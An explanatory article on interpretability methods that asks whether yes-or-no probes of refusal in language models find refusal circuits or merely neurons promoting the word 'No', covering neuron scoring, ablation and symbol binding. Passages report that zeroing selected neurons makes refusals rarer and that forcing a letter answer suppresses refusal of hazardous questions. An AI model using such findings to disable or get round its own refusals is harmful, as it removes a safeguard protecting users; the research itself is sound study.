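# Forced-choice probes of refusal in language models: do they find the behaviour or the answer word?

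## What a forced-choice probe of refusal is meant to find

Companies train chat models to turn down some requests, such as a request for help with a fraud. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and they want to know which parts of a model produce it. One method is a forced-choice probe, a prompt that asks the model a question about a request and restricts it to a few fixed one-word answers. Researchers then measure the model's internal state as it answers to find which parts contributed most to the word it gave.

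If a user asks for a text message that will trick a pensioner into handing over her bank password, a well-trained model replies with something like "I can't help with that", perhaps with a sentence about fraud. The forced-choice version quotes the same request and adds: "Will you help with this? Answer Yes or No." The model answers "No". Both replies look like refusals, but the same parts of the model may not produce both. The parts that score high in the probe may be those that help the model correctly answer "No" when asked whether Paris is in Italy.

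### From the prompt to the first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. After processing the prompt, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The software then picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The first word of an answer therefore depends on the logits at a single position, the last one in the prompt.

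What happens inside the model before that point is mostly addition. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how far each component's addition raised or lowered the logit of a given word. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, grants such estimates a loosely causal reading, so long as one ignores the normalisation step before the output.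 It also points out that logits reveal components that push an answer down. Probabilities tend to hide these, since softmax squeezes all the low scores towards zero.

The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, count 350,208 of them in the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each neuron has an activation, a number that varies with the input, and an output direction, a vector that is fixed after training. The neuron adds its activation times its direction to the residual stream, so the input can change how much it adds along that line but not the line itself.

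### Why researchers ask for one word, and why they look at neurons

Free-text refusals are hard to count, partly because some replies comply only in part. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts refusals by form and stated reason, models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in another 4%. How researchers classify partial replies can change the results a good deal. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had models predict their own refusals and compared the predictions with what they then did. For the Claude and GPT models, the measured accuracy of the predictions moved by 15 to 32 points depending on whether partial refusals counted as refusals. Researchers usually have other language models grade the replies, and these judges do not always agree. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of judges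 agreed on 96.8 to 99.7% of replies in the main experiment but on only 85.0 to 94.1% in a separate benchmark run.

A one-word answer needs no grader, because a researcher can compute the logit gap at a single position. The gap is the score of one set of answer tokens minus the score of another (here "No" minus "Yes"). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, recommends such differences because they are close to linear in the residual stream, which lets a researcher divide them among components, and because they register partial effects before the answer flips. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as a component that responds to the instruction to answer in one word. The main concern here is a component that favours "No" over "Yes" on every question, which the subtraction does not cancel.

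How well the first token predicts refusal depends on which tokens are compared. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of typical refusal openings ("I", "Sorry") with those of typical compliance openings ("Sure", "Here"), and the sign of the difference matched the text that followed on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported much worse results for older models answering multiple-choice questions, where first-token scores heavily misrepresented the written answers, especially when refusal was likely. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues used words that the models begin their replies with anyway, whereas a multiple-choice format imposes its own. A yes-or-no probe of refusal is closer to the multiple-choice case.

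The choice of neurons as units needs more defence, because many researchers hold that single neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may spread over many neurons. These researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues tested whether this step is necessary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured the logit of the matching verb form ("are") minus that of the other ("is"). They ranked units by their contribution to this difference, then ran one test with all but the top units set to their average activations and another with only the top units set to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect result on both tests, a circuit as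 sparse as the one built from autoencoder features. Much of the improvement came from using activations inside the feed-forward block, which gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the block's output.

It is therefore reasonable to search for a short list of neurons, and the search requires no auxiliary network. For refusal, though, the finding on subject-verb agreement only justifies the search. Agreement is a narrow task, and it was measured as a choice between two words. A small set of neurons can control such a choice without representing anything beyond the two words.

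An example from the same study shows the problem more plainly than any refusal experiment. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. One group was about Texas, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model named the capital of a different state. They called another group "Say Austin", and the automatically generated description of one of its neurons is words ending in "un". Both groups passed the same threshold and are part of how the model arrives at "Austin", but the "un" neuron is clearly not a Texas neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a neuron's input behaviour (what activates it) from its output behaviour (which tokens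 it promotes), and *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) makes a similar distinction for autoencoder features.

### Four things behind one "No"

When the model answers "No" to the question about the pensioner, up to four things happen at once. The model detects that the request is harmful. It decides to refuse, meaning only that it enters an internal state that leads to refusal in whatever words. It gives a negative answer to a question. And it outputs the token "No". Swapping in a harmless request for comparison changes all four together, so a neuron that reacts to the swap could be involved in any of them.

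There is good evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless requests that the model refused grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with other refused requests at the second. The models are small and now old, but the pattern held in all three.

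Language models also have a general bias towards negative answers, although its size and direction are less settled than some of the literature suggests. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put questions about legal texts to five models. When he replaced a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void") with a yes-or-no question, the number of answers for the second option, now "No", rose by 31 to 203% in English. He concludes that the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but his counts do not support this when "no" signals agreement. In the wording "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid, which was the first option in the neutral wording. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option 2,915 times in the neutral wording but said "no" only 1,390 times in this one. If its judgements were stable and it were simply biased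 towards "no", the count would have risen, but it fell for all five models.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, have the better design. They asked eight recent models about the same moral stories in six languages, and asked each question in both directions ("Was it wrong?", "Was it right?") to separate a preference for a word from the judgement. Under plain questions, they found a preference for "no" in every combination of model and language. The mean was 0.11 on a scale that halves the difference between the two wordings, so the share of replies that judged an act wrong was about 22 percentage points lower on average when the question named "wrong" than when it named the opposite. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias to "yes" in some models and to "no" in others, so it is safer to measure the bias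 separately for each model and task.

The token "No" is also not a reliable sign of a negative answer. Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule to interpret the yes or no that opened a reply. By that rule, it conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions. A negative answer can also be "B", "False" or "Nein", and "No" can open a reply that is not negative, as in "No problem, here is the draft."

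### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Suppose a probe finds neurons that contribute strongly to "No" on harmful requests. They may belong to the behavioural circuit, the set of components that causes refusal however the model words it, or to a response-token circuit, the set of components that raises the probability of "No" whatever the question. Both hypotheses predict the original result, in which the neurons are active on harmful requests and quiet on harmless ones, and removing them makes "No" less likely. Testing more harmful requests in the same format will not distinguish between these hypotheses, so the prompt itself has to change.

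| Change to the prompt | Neurons of the behavioural circuit | Neurons of the response-token circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "Is Paris in Italy? Answer Yes or No." | Quiet; removal leaves "No" as likely as before | Active; removal makes "No" less likely |
| Answer code: "Will you refuse this? Answer Yes or No." | Active on harmful requests, where the answer is now "Yes" | Quiet on harmful requests; active on harmless ones, where the answer is now "No" |
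| Output format: the plain request, with a free reply | Active; removal makes refusals rarer | Quiet when the refusal opens with "I can't"; removal leaves the refusal rate unchanged |

Label reversal changes the answer code, so that "Yes" rather than "No" stands for refusal. A neuron's output direction is fixed, so one that writes "No" directly into the output cannot help produce a refusal coded as "Yes". A neuron in the behavioural circuit has to write something more abstract, which later layers translate into whichever word the code requires. Its direct link to "No" may be weak, in which case a score that favours direct links will miss it.

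Neurons for negative answers in general follow the right-hand column in the first two rows, so a researcher cannot use those rows to distinguish them from neurons for the token "No". To do that, the researcher would have to keep the question the same and replace "No" with another code, such as "B". The difference matters for describing such a neuron correctly, but neither kind is specific to refusal.

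Gondil's experiment uses the reversed code. He asked models whether they would refuse a request, so "yes" meant refusal, and their predictions matched their later behaviour in 80.0 to 95.7% of cases. The weakest of the four, Llama 3.1 405B, distinguished the two kinds of request well but predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it nearly always answered, only 68.7% of its predictions were right. The model may overestimate how often it refuses, or it may simply tend to answer "yes". The data cannot distinguish these explanations because Gondil used only one answer code, and he did not examine the models' internals.

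The change of output format is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the format can alter the behaviour itself. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two models answered hazardous questions when they had to pick a letter, including questions they mostly refused in open-ended form. If something similar happens with "Yes" and "No", the behavioural circuit may be inactive during the probe, and its neurons would not appear on the list. Free text also has answer words. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an internal direction that marked "don't know" replies turned out to encode their opening words.

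No published study appears to have tested neurons from a yes-or-no refusal probe under all three changes. Zhao and colleagues come closest, using a reversed answer code, but they tested directions in the residual stream, not neurons. The evidence for choosing between the hypotheses is therefore indirect and comes from letter choices, probes of correctness and refusals in free text.

### Part of the path, but not specific to refusal

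Both hypotheses can be true of the same neuron. In a yes-or-no prompt, a decision to refuse may well reach the output through a neuron that promotes "No" in every context. Removing that neuron does weaken the model's refusal in that format, but it is a mistake to call it a refusal neuron. The name implies that disabling it disables refusal, or that monitoring it can predict refusals. Neither follows if the neuron also promotes "No" when the model is asked whether Paris is in Italy.

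Neurons can also be shared between behaviours without being tied to any answer word. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) searches for neurons linked to a different behaviour, in which a model remarks in its written reasoning that it is probably being tested. Intervening on 30,000 of these neurons in QwQ-32B lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while the same intervention on matched random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. These rates are for a fixed set of questions where the reasoning contained no such remarks with or without the intervention. The effect on refusal is modest for such a large set of neurons.

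## How neurons are scored, and why answer words score high

When the prompt is a yes-or-no question, the usual scoring methods can rank a neuron near the top even if it promotes "No" in every context, which can harm a study of refusal. The formulas show why. The reasons are clearest in perturbation probing, the method of Liu and colleagues, because it splits a neuron's score into a factor that depends only on the model's weights and a factor that depends on the prompts.

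### From the logit gap to a score for each neuron

The method begins with the logit gap. With a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal openings and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of compliance openings, the gap for a prompt $X$ is

$$F(X) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_t(X) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(X)$$

Here $z_t(X)$ is the logit of token $t$ at the position where the reply begins. If $F$ is positive, the refusal tokens have higher logits on average. Liu and colleagues suggest filling the two sets from a pilot run, by generating five replies per condition and collecting the first token of each.

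Changing the sets adapts $F$ to another behaviour. With "No" in one set and "Yes" in the other, $F$ measures disagreement. Liu and colleagues used this version for questions with a false premise, but scored refusal in free text. A forced-choice probe of refusal applies the "Yes"/"No" version to harmful requests.

The matrix that turns the model's final state $h$ into logits, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector $u_t$ for every token. The logit of a token is the dot product of its vector with $h$, which is large when the two point the same way. The gap is therefore a dot product too:

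$$F = d_F \cdot h + b, \qquad d_F = \bar{u}_{\mathcal{R}} - \bar{u}_{\mathcal{A}}$$

The bars denote averages over each set, and $b$ is constant across prompts. Liu and colleagues call $d_F$ the "behavioral direction", but "answer direction" would describe it better, because it is computed only from the vectors of the chosen words.

The output direction of a neuron $n$ is a column of a weight matrix, written $W_{\text{down}}[:,n]$, so one unit of activation directly changes the gap by

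$$c_n = d_F \cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,n]$$

This is the neuron's coupling. If the coupling is positive, a positive activation pushes the output towards the refusal tokens, and if it is negative, towards the compliance tokens. Activations in these models can also be negative, which reverses the direction of the push. Computing the coupling requires the weights but no prompts.

The prompts enter through the second factor. Liu and colleagues run the model on a harmful request and again on a version with two adjacent letters swapped in the incriminating word, such as "metahmphetamine". A person can still read it, but the word breaks into different tokens and the model is less likely to recognise it. The change in the neuron's activation between the two runs is $\Delta a_n$, and the signed importance is

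$$I_n = c_n \times \Delta a_n$$

The sum of these products over all neurons approximates the change in the gap, but leaves out whatever the attention blocks write directly. With several prompts, the method ranks all neurons by the root mean square of each neuron's products across prompts and keeps the top 50. It needs two forward passes per prompt and no gradients.

Liu and colleagues subtract the original activation from the scrambled one, so a neuron that supports refusal less after scrambling gets a negative score. For a yes-or-no probe, it is easier to subtract the activation on the harmless prompt from the activation on the harmful one, so that a positive score means the neuron pushes towards "No" on harmful requests. The order of subtraction does not affect the ranking.

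In their list for Qwen3-4B, the top neuron has a score of −2.063 and the twentieth −0.319. Neuron 2290 in the last layer has a score of −0.514 and an activation change of 12.3, so its coupling must be about −0.04. It ranks eleventh despite this small coupling because its activation changes so much.

The arithmetic accounts for the gap well on this model. When Liu and colleagues set the top 50 neurons to zero, the change in the linear gap was within 3.7% of the amount predicted from the couplings and activations. On Llama-3.2-3B, the measured change was 11 to 37% larger than predicted, depending on how many neurons they removed. These tests confirm that a neuron's score tracks its effect on the scores of the chosen words, but they don't show whether those neurons produce refusal.

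### What the two factors contain

With one token in each set, the coupling becomes

$$c_n = u_{\text{No}}\cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,n] \;-\; u_{\text{Yes}}\cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,n]$$

The first term is what one unit of activation adds directly to the logit of "No", and the second is what it adds to the logit of "Yes". The coupling therefore measures how strongly the neuron directly pushes the output toward "No" rather than "Yes". It has no term for the request, harm or refusal, so a neuron has the same coupling whether the question is about a pensioner's bank password or whether Paris is in Italy.

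Any information about refusal in the score must come from $\Delta a_n$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor is specific to a task on its own, but argue that the product is, because it selects neurons that both respond to the change of prompt and couple to the chosen gap. This is a sensible reason to use both factors, since a component can push steadily towards refusal without responding to harm. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example. It measures how closely each component's output aligns with the refusal direction, which is the difference between average residual-stream vectors on refused and non-refused prompts. The feed-forward blocks wrote towards that direction about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, whereas several attention heads did so only on harmful ones.

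In a yes-or-no probe, however, a neuron that only writes "No" meets both conditions. It couples to the gap by definition, and it responds to the change of prompt because the answer has changed. Choosing prompts more carefully does not avoid this, because under a fixed answer code, flipping the decision always flips the answer word. This holds even for prompt changes that meet Liu and colleagues' requirement of flipping the decision and leaving the rest of the structure alone.

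A simple model makes the problem explicit. Suppose a neuron's activation is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each of the four things that happen together when the model answers "No" to a harmful request:

$$a_n = a_0 + \alpha H + \beta R + \gamma N + \kappa W$$

$H$ is 1 if the model has detected harm, $R$ if it has decided to refuse, $N$ if its answer is negative and $W$ if it is about to output "No"; otherwise each is 0. Real neurons need not add things up so neatly. Swapping a harmless request for a harmful one changes all four from 0 to 1, so

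$$I_n = c_n(\alpha + \beta + \gamma + \kappa)$$

One measurement cannot separate four unknowns. For example, if two neurons have equal couplings, one with $\beta = 2$ and zeros elsewhere has the same score as one with $\kappa = 2$ and zeros elsewhere.

A control question can remove answer-word neurons from the list. The pair "Is Paris in Italy?" and "Is Paris in France?" changes only $N$ and $W$, so its score is $c_n(\gamma + \kappa)$, and subtracting it from the first score leaves $c_n(\alpha + \beta)$. The remainder still contains the coupling $c_n$, so the control cannot add neurons that drive refusal but write neither "No" nor "Yes". Their coupling is close to zero, and so are their scores on both pairs.

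### A worked example

Suppose a model has two hypothetical neurons. The first directly raises the logit of "No" and is active whenever the answer is "No". The second detects harm, and later layers use its output, but it has almost no direct effect on the logit of either answer word.

| Invented neuron | Coupling $c_n$ | Activation change $\Delta a_n$ | Score $I_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-word neuron | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
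| Harm detector used by later layers | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |

The harm detector responds twice as strongly to the request as the answer-word neuron does, yet its score is an eighth as large. It may also cause the answer-word neuron's activity. If later layers turn the detection of harm into a decision to refuse, and that decision into "No", then removing the detector would also silence the answer-word neuron, and the gap would shrink by 1.35 rather than 0.15. The score leaves out this indirect effect because it counts only what each neuron writes directly into the output.

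Repeating the probe with the question "Will you refuse this?", so that "Yes" stands for refusal, would not reveal the problem in the ranking. To keep positive scores for refusal, the researcher has to swap the two token sets, which reverses the sign of every coupling. The answer-word neuron now has a coupling of −0.8. It is active on the harmless request, where the answer is now "No", so its activation change is −1.5 and its score is again 1.2. The harm detector has a coupling of −0.05 and an unchanged activation change of 3, so its score is −0.15. The answer-word neuron appears at the top of both lists with the same sign, which a researcher could easily mistake for a successful replication. Comparing the activation changes before multiplication distinguishes the two neurons, because only the answer-word neuron's change reverses sign.

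Liu and colleagues use the score to pick candidate neurons, which they then test in three ways. They set the neurons to zero and check whether the gap falls. They copy activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and check whether refusal appears. Finally, they restore the original activations on a scrambled prompt and check whether the gap recovers. In a yes-or-no probe, the invented answer-word neuron would do well on all three tests, because zeroing it lowers "No", copying its activation raises "No", and restoring its activation brings "No" back. To catch this error, at least one test has to measure something other than the gap used to rank the neurons.

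The position of the real high-scoring neurons adds to the concern. Eight of the top twenty in Qwen3-4B are in the last layer. No later layer can use their output, so they can only raise or lower the logits of words at that position in the text. They can still matter for refusal, since a refusal has to be put into words somewhere, but they cannot be harm detectors of the second kind in the table. This fits what *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* found in two Gemma models, where autoencoder features that closely match what is in the input are typical of early layers and features that strongly affect the output words appear later.

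Replacing the coupling with a measure that includes later layers would solve part of the problem. Liu and colleagues do this for Gemma models, whose extra normalisation step makes the plain coupling unreliable. They raise and lower a neuron's activation slightly, measure $F$ each time and divide the difference in $F$ by the difference in activation. Because the rest of the model runs normally, the result includes the neuron's effects through later layers.

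Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate a similar quantity, which takes less compute when there are many components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies it to a logit difference for refusal and warns that a component's score can have the opposite sign from its true causal effect. The paper also says that such scores miss indirect effects, which seems too strong because the gradient passes through the later layers. However, the gradient treats those layers' response as linear, so the score can be badly wrong for large changes. Either measure would score the harm detector more fairly if its effect showed up in small changes, but neither would lower the answer-word neuron's score, because both still measure the effect on "No" minus "Yes".

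There is evidence that neurons like those in the second row of the table exist. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports that neurons which control refusal write almost at right angles to the direction that separates the answer words, so they score low on measures of direct writing.

### Ranking by activation change alone

The obvious alternative is to drop the coupling. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, do so in a method they call contrastive neuron attribution. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts $\mathcal{P}^+$ and a set of harmless prompts $\mathcal{P}^-$, record every neuron's activation at the last token, and take the difference between the two averages:

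$$\delta_n = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}^+} a_n(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^-|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}^-} a_n(x)$$

They keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, which would be about 350 in a model the size of Qwen3-4B. The sample prompts are similar in form, such as "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I bake a cake?". They used 100 prompts of each kind for their main refusal benchmark and eight for other tasks.

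By this measure, the invented harm detector ranks above the answer-word neuron, with a change of 3 compared with 1.5. The ranking also does not depend on which words the researcher thinks a refusal begins with. In Herring and colleagues' experiments, the models replied freely, and zeroing the selected neurons made refusals much rarer.

The advantage shrinks under a forced choice. Suppose a researcher adds "Will you help with this? Answer Yes or No." to every prompt and computes the same averages. In the simple model above, $\delta_n$ then equals $\alpha + \beta + \gamma + \kappa$, the same sum as before without the coupling factor. A neuron with a large $\kappa$ is still selected. Averaging over 100 prompts does not remove $\kappa$, because harm, refusal and "No" occur together in every prompt.

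Herring and colleagues filter out neurons that are active regardless of content. They run a variety of prompts and exclude any neuron that is among the most active 0.1% on at least 80% of them. A neuron that is active only before "No" would pass this filter unless most of the prompts called for that answer.

Raw differences also tend to favour neurons whose activations cover a wide range, which may place more late-layer neurons on the list. Liu and colleagues compared average residual-stream vectors in Qwen3-4B for two contrasting sets of prompts. The length of the difference was 0.33 at the first layer and 221 at the last. Neuron activations are a different quantity, but if they grow similarly with depth, a ranking without rescaling will consist mostly of late-layer neurons.

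The neurons listed by Herring and colleagues are concentrated in the late layers, for other tasks as well as refusal. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the last three of 16 layers contained 87.0% of the top 200 neurons for refusal, 86.5% for capital cities and 82.5% for subject-verb agreement. The base model refused only 2% of harmful prompts, yet 82.0% of its supposed refusal neurons were in the same layers. A neuron's late position is therefore not evidence that it is involved in refusal.

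Differences between averages also reflect what the prompts are about. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the difference between the average states for "don't know" replies and for wrong answers also reflected the topic of the questions and how recent their subject was. Lock-picking and baking are also different topics, so some of the neurons that separate them may have nothing to do with harm.

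Liu and colleagues object to ranking neurons by activation change alone. When they did so, removing 50 neurons was less effective than removing 10, because some of the additional neurons pushed the other way and partly cancelled the effect. This is a good reason to include the coupling to the gap if the aim is to move the gap, but a weaker one if the aim is to find refusal, because the cancellation occurs in the gap, where a ranking that includes the coupling already has an advantage.

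### Changing the word while the behaviour stays the same

If high scores reflect the answer word, choosing a different word should change the list of top-scoring neurons even though the model's behaviour is the same. Liu and colleagues checked this in three ways on their refusal probe. Reducing the compliance tokens from five to two kept 78 to 86% of the top 50 neurons. Increasing the refusal tokens from one to three kept 54%. Using an entirely different refusal token kept 30%, or 15 of the 50.

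They regard the last result as expected, because another token defines another answer direction, which in their view identifies another circuit. They conclude that the method is "appropriately sensitive to the choice of observable". Another reading is that the ranking follows the answer word. In support of this reading, changing the token sets changes only the couplings in the score. The prompts and the model stay the same, so every $\Delta a_n$ and the model's decision to refuse do too. The change in couplings alone replaced 35 of the 50 neurons.

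A rough calculation shows how much of this the vocabulary could explain. It assumes that all word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and that there are five compliance tokens except where the check reduces them to two. These assumptions determine the cosine between the old and new answer directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change to the token sets | Overlap that Liu and colleagues found in the top 50 | Cosine of old and new answer direction in the idealised calculation |
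|---|---|---|
| Compliance tokens reduced from five to two | 78–86% | 0.89 |
| Refusal tokens increased from one to three | 54% | 0.67 |
| A different refusal token | 30% | 0.17 |

The order is the same in both columns. This match is limited evidence, because real word vectors are not at right angles and related words such as "I" and "I'm" probably have similar vectors. But the calculation still predicts which changes disturb the list most without using any information about refusal.

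The 15 neurons that survived the change of refusal token might be a core group that contributes to refusal in any wording. But they could equally be neurons that push against "Sure" and "Here", since those words stayed in the formula and contributed to both rankings. Telling these explanations apart would require replacing the compliance tokens as well.

Changing the prompts while keeping the answer words alters the list of top neurons less than changing the refusal word does. When Liu and colleagues split their prompts at random, the two halves shared 47 of their top 50 neurons. With three different ways of disguising the harmful content, the lists overlapped by 31 to 36 neurons. Switching to prompts about suicide kept 66% of the top neurons, although the most important neuron on the general list dropped out of the top 500.

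Another result in the same paper is hard to explain if refusal has a single circuit. The researchers scored neurons separately for successive words of a refusal ("I", "can", "'t", "provide") and found that the sets shared only 1 to 5 of 50 neurons. They conclude that each position has an independent circuit. But "I can't provide" presumably reflects a single decision to refuse, so these look more like circuits for the individual words. This comparison is more confounded than the change of token, however, because the preceding text and the activations also differ between positions.

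Overlap figures are limited evidence in either direction. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used two attribution methods to rank rows of weight matrices by how much they supported compliance with harmful requests. Each row produces one output of a layer and is not the same unit as a neuron in perturbation probing. Setting the top rows to zero made models refuse more, while zeroing random rows in the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B had far less effect. Yet the two methods' lists of top rows had only 3 to 6% in common. If many different sets can change the same behaviour, a low overlap does not prove that two lists belong to different behaviours. Some of the 35 neurons that dropped out when the refusal token changed may well contribute to refusal, and the new word may just have raised others above them in the ranking.

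High overlap is also weak evidence that a score measures what it should. Eswar and colleagues also tested a ranking by average activation size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking was almost the same with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). Yet when they removed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the model's ability to predict text collapsed. The overlap of 47 out of 50 from the random split therefore shows that the score is reproducible, but a score for answer words would be reproducible too.

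Whether Liu and colleagues are right about separate circuits depends on what "circuit" means. If it means whatever moves a chosen logit gap, then a different gap has a different circuit by definition, and no result could contradict them. If it means the components that make the model refuse, there is reason to doubt their claim, because changing the token changed the list of components without changing the refusals.

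In free text, researchers can reduce the problem by averaging over many openings. Eswar and colleagues used up to 40 phrases on each side so that no single word dominated, although they concede that a model that had only learned to begin like a refusal would pass their test. A yes-or-no probe can't average this way because it has only one word on each side. Replacing "No" and "Yes" with "B" and "A" changes both words, and in the idealised calculation the cosine between the old and new answer directions is zero. Any neurons that stayed on the list would then be there for some reason other than a shared answer word.

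## How a model turns a decision into a letter or a yes

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to settle on an option and then output the letter next to that option in the prompt. Researchers call the second step symbol binding, and a model can fail at it even when it has the relevant knowledge. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on exam questions with four options. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, but scored 32% when the researchers compared the texts of the options instead of the letters. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. It was also the only version to beat chance on a test that only required matching a word to its letter.

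*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) finds the same gap in other models. Taking the answer from certain attention heads instead of the output letter improved results for LLaMA models by up to 16%. Attention heads are the parallel units of an attention block, and each one copies information from selected earlier positions in the text.

A yes-or-no probe of refusal similarly requires the model to express its decision in one of two permitted words. If the decision and the word arise in different places in the model, where a researcher measures determines which of them the probe finds. The best evidence on this comes from tasks in which the model answers with a letter.

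### Where the letter appears

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses activation patching, copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another, to find where the model determines the letter. The researchers ran a model on a question whose right answer was A, then on the same question with the options reordered so that the right answer was B. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the residual-stream vector at the last position with the one from the second run. If the output changes from A to B, the vector at that layer already determines the letter.

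In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, a single attention head at layer 24 caused the change. Later layers then raised the score of the chosen letter, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed a similar pattern, although the important layers differed.

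Unusual labels changed the timing. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model first assigned some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29. Patching between a prompt with letters and the same prompt with numbers also identified layer 29. The paper suggests that layer 24 may encode the correct option's position in the list, and that layer 29 may encode the token at that position.

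The experiments could not fully test this suggested two-stage account because they intervened only at the last position of the prompt. They would have missed a choice the model made while still processing the options.

### Separating the option from its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined those earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They used 2,365 school science questions and 100 simple prompts of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" Each prompt listed four options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter.

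Wong and colleagues mainly used linear classifiers, which predict something from a weighted sum of the numbers in a residual-stream vector. If a classifier predicts well, the vector contains the information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it. The first classifier took the vector at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was the answer. It was weak in early layers, improved through the middle ones and remained good to the end. They trained it on the science questions and applied it unchanged to the colour questions, where it picked the right option every time in layers 12–27 of the Llama model and 20–35 of the Qwen model.

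A second classifier predicted which of the four options was the answer, using only positions after the list. At the line break after the list, it did well in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

These results alone do not show what the second classifier detects. In an ordinary list the first option is always A, so a classifier that predicts "A" may be detecting either the letter or the first position. A refusal probe has the same confound when every refusal is a "No". Wong and colleagues separated letter from position by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in their original order. They then scored the unchanged classifier's predictions against both the new letter of the right option and its position in the list.

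At the end of the list, the classifier failed to predict the right option's letter at any layer, but it predicted the option's place in the list well in the middle layers. Close to the answer, it predicted the letter almost perfectly in the late layers, but its predictions of the place became much worse. The model therefore represents which option is right before it represents which letter to output, and the two representations are at different tokens as well as in different layers.

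Wong and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. In an example original prompt, the right answer, "white", is option A and "grey" is option B. One altered prompt swaps the letters and another swaps the texts, so the right letter in both is B. The researchers copied states from the original prompt into the altered ones at the line breaks after the two options. They then measured how far the logit of "A" recovered, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They matched the options either by text (white to white) or by letter (A to A). They copied either the whole vector or only its component along the direction the first classifier had learned. This component works as a correctness score for the option.

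| Model and change to the prompt | Score only, matched by text | Score only, matched by letter | Whole vector, matched by text | Whole vector, matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama, texts swapped | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, texts swapped | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

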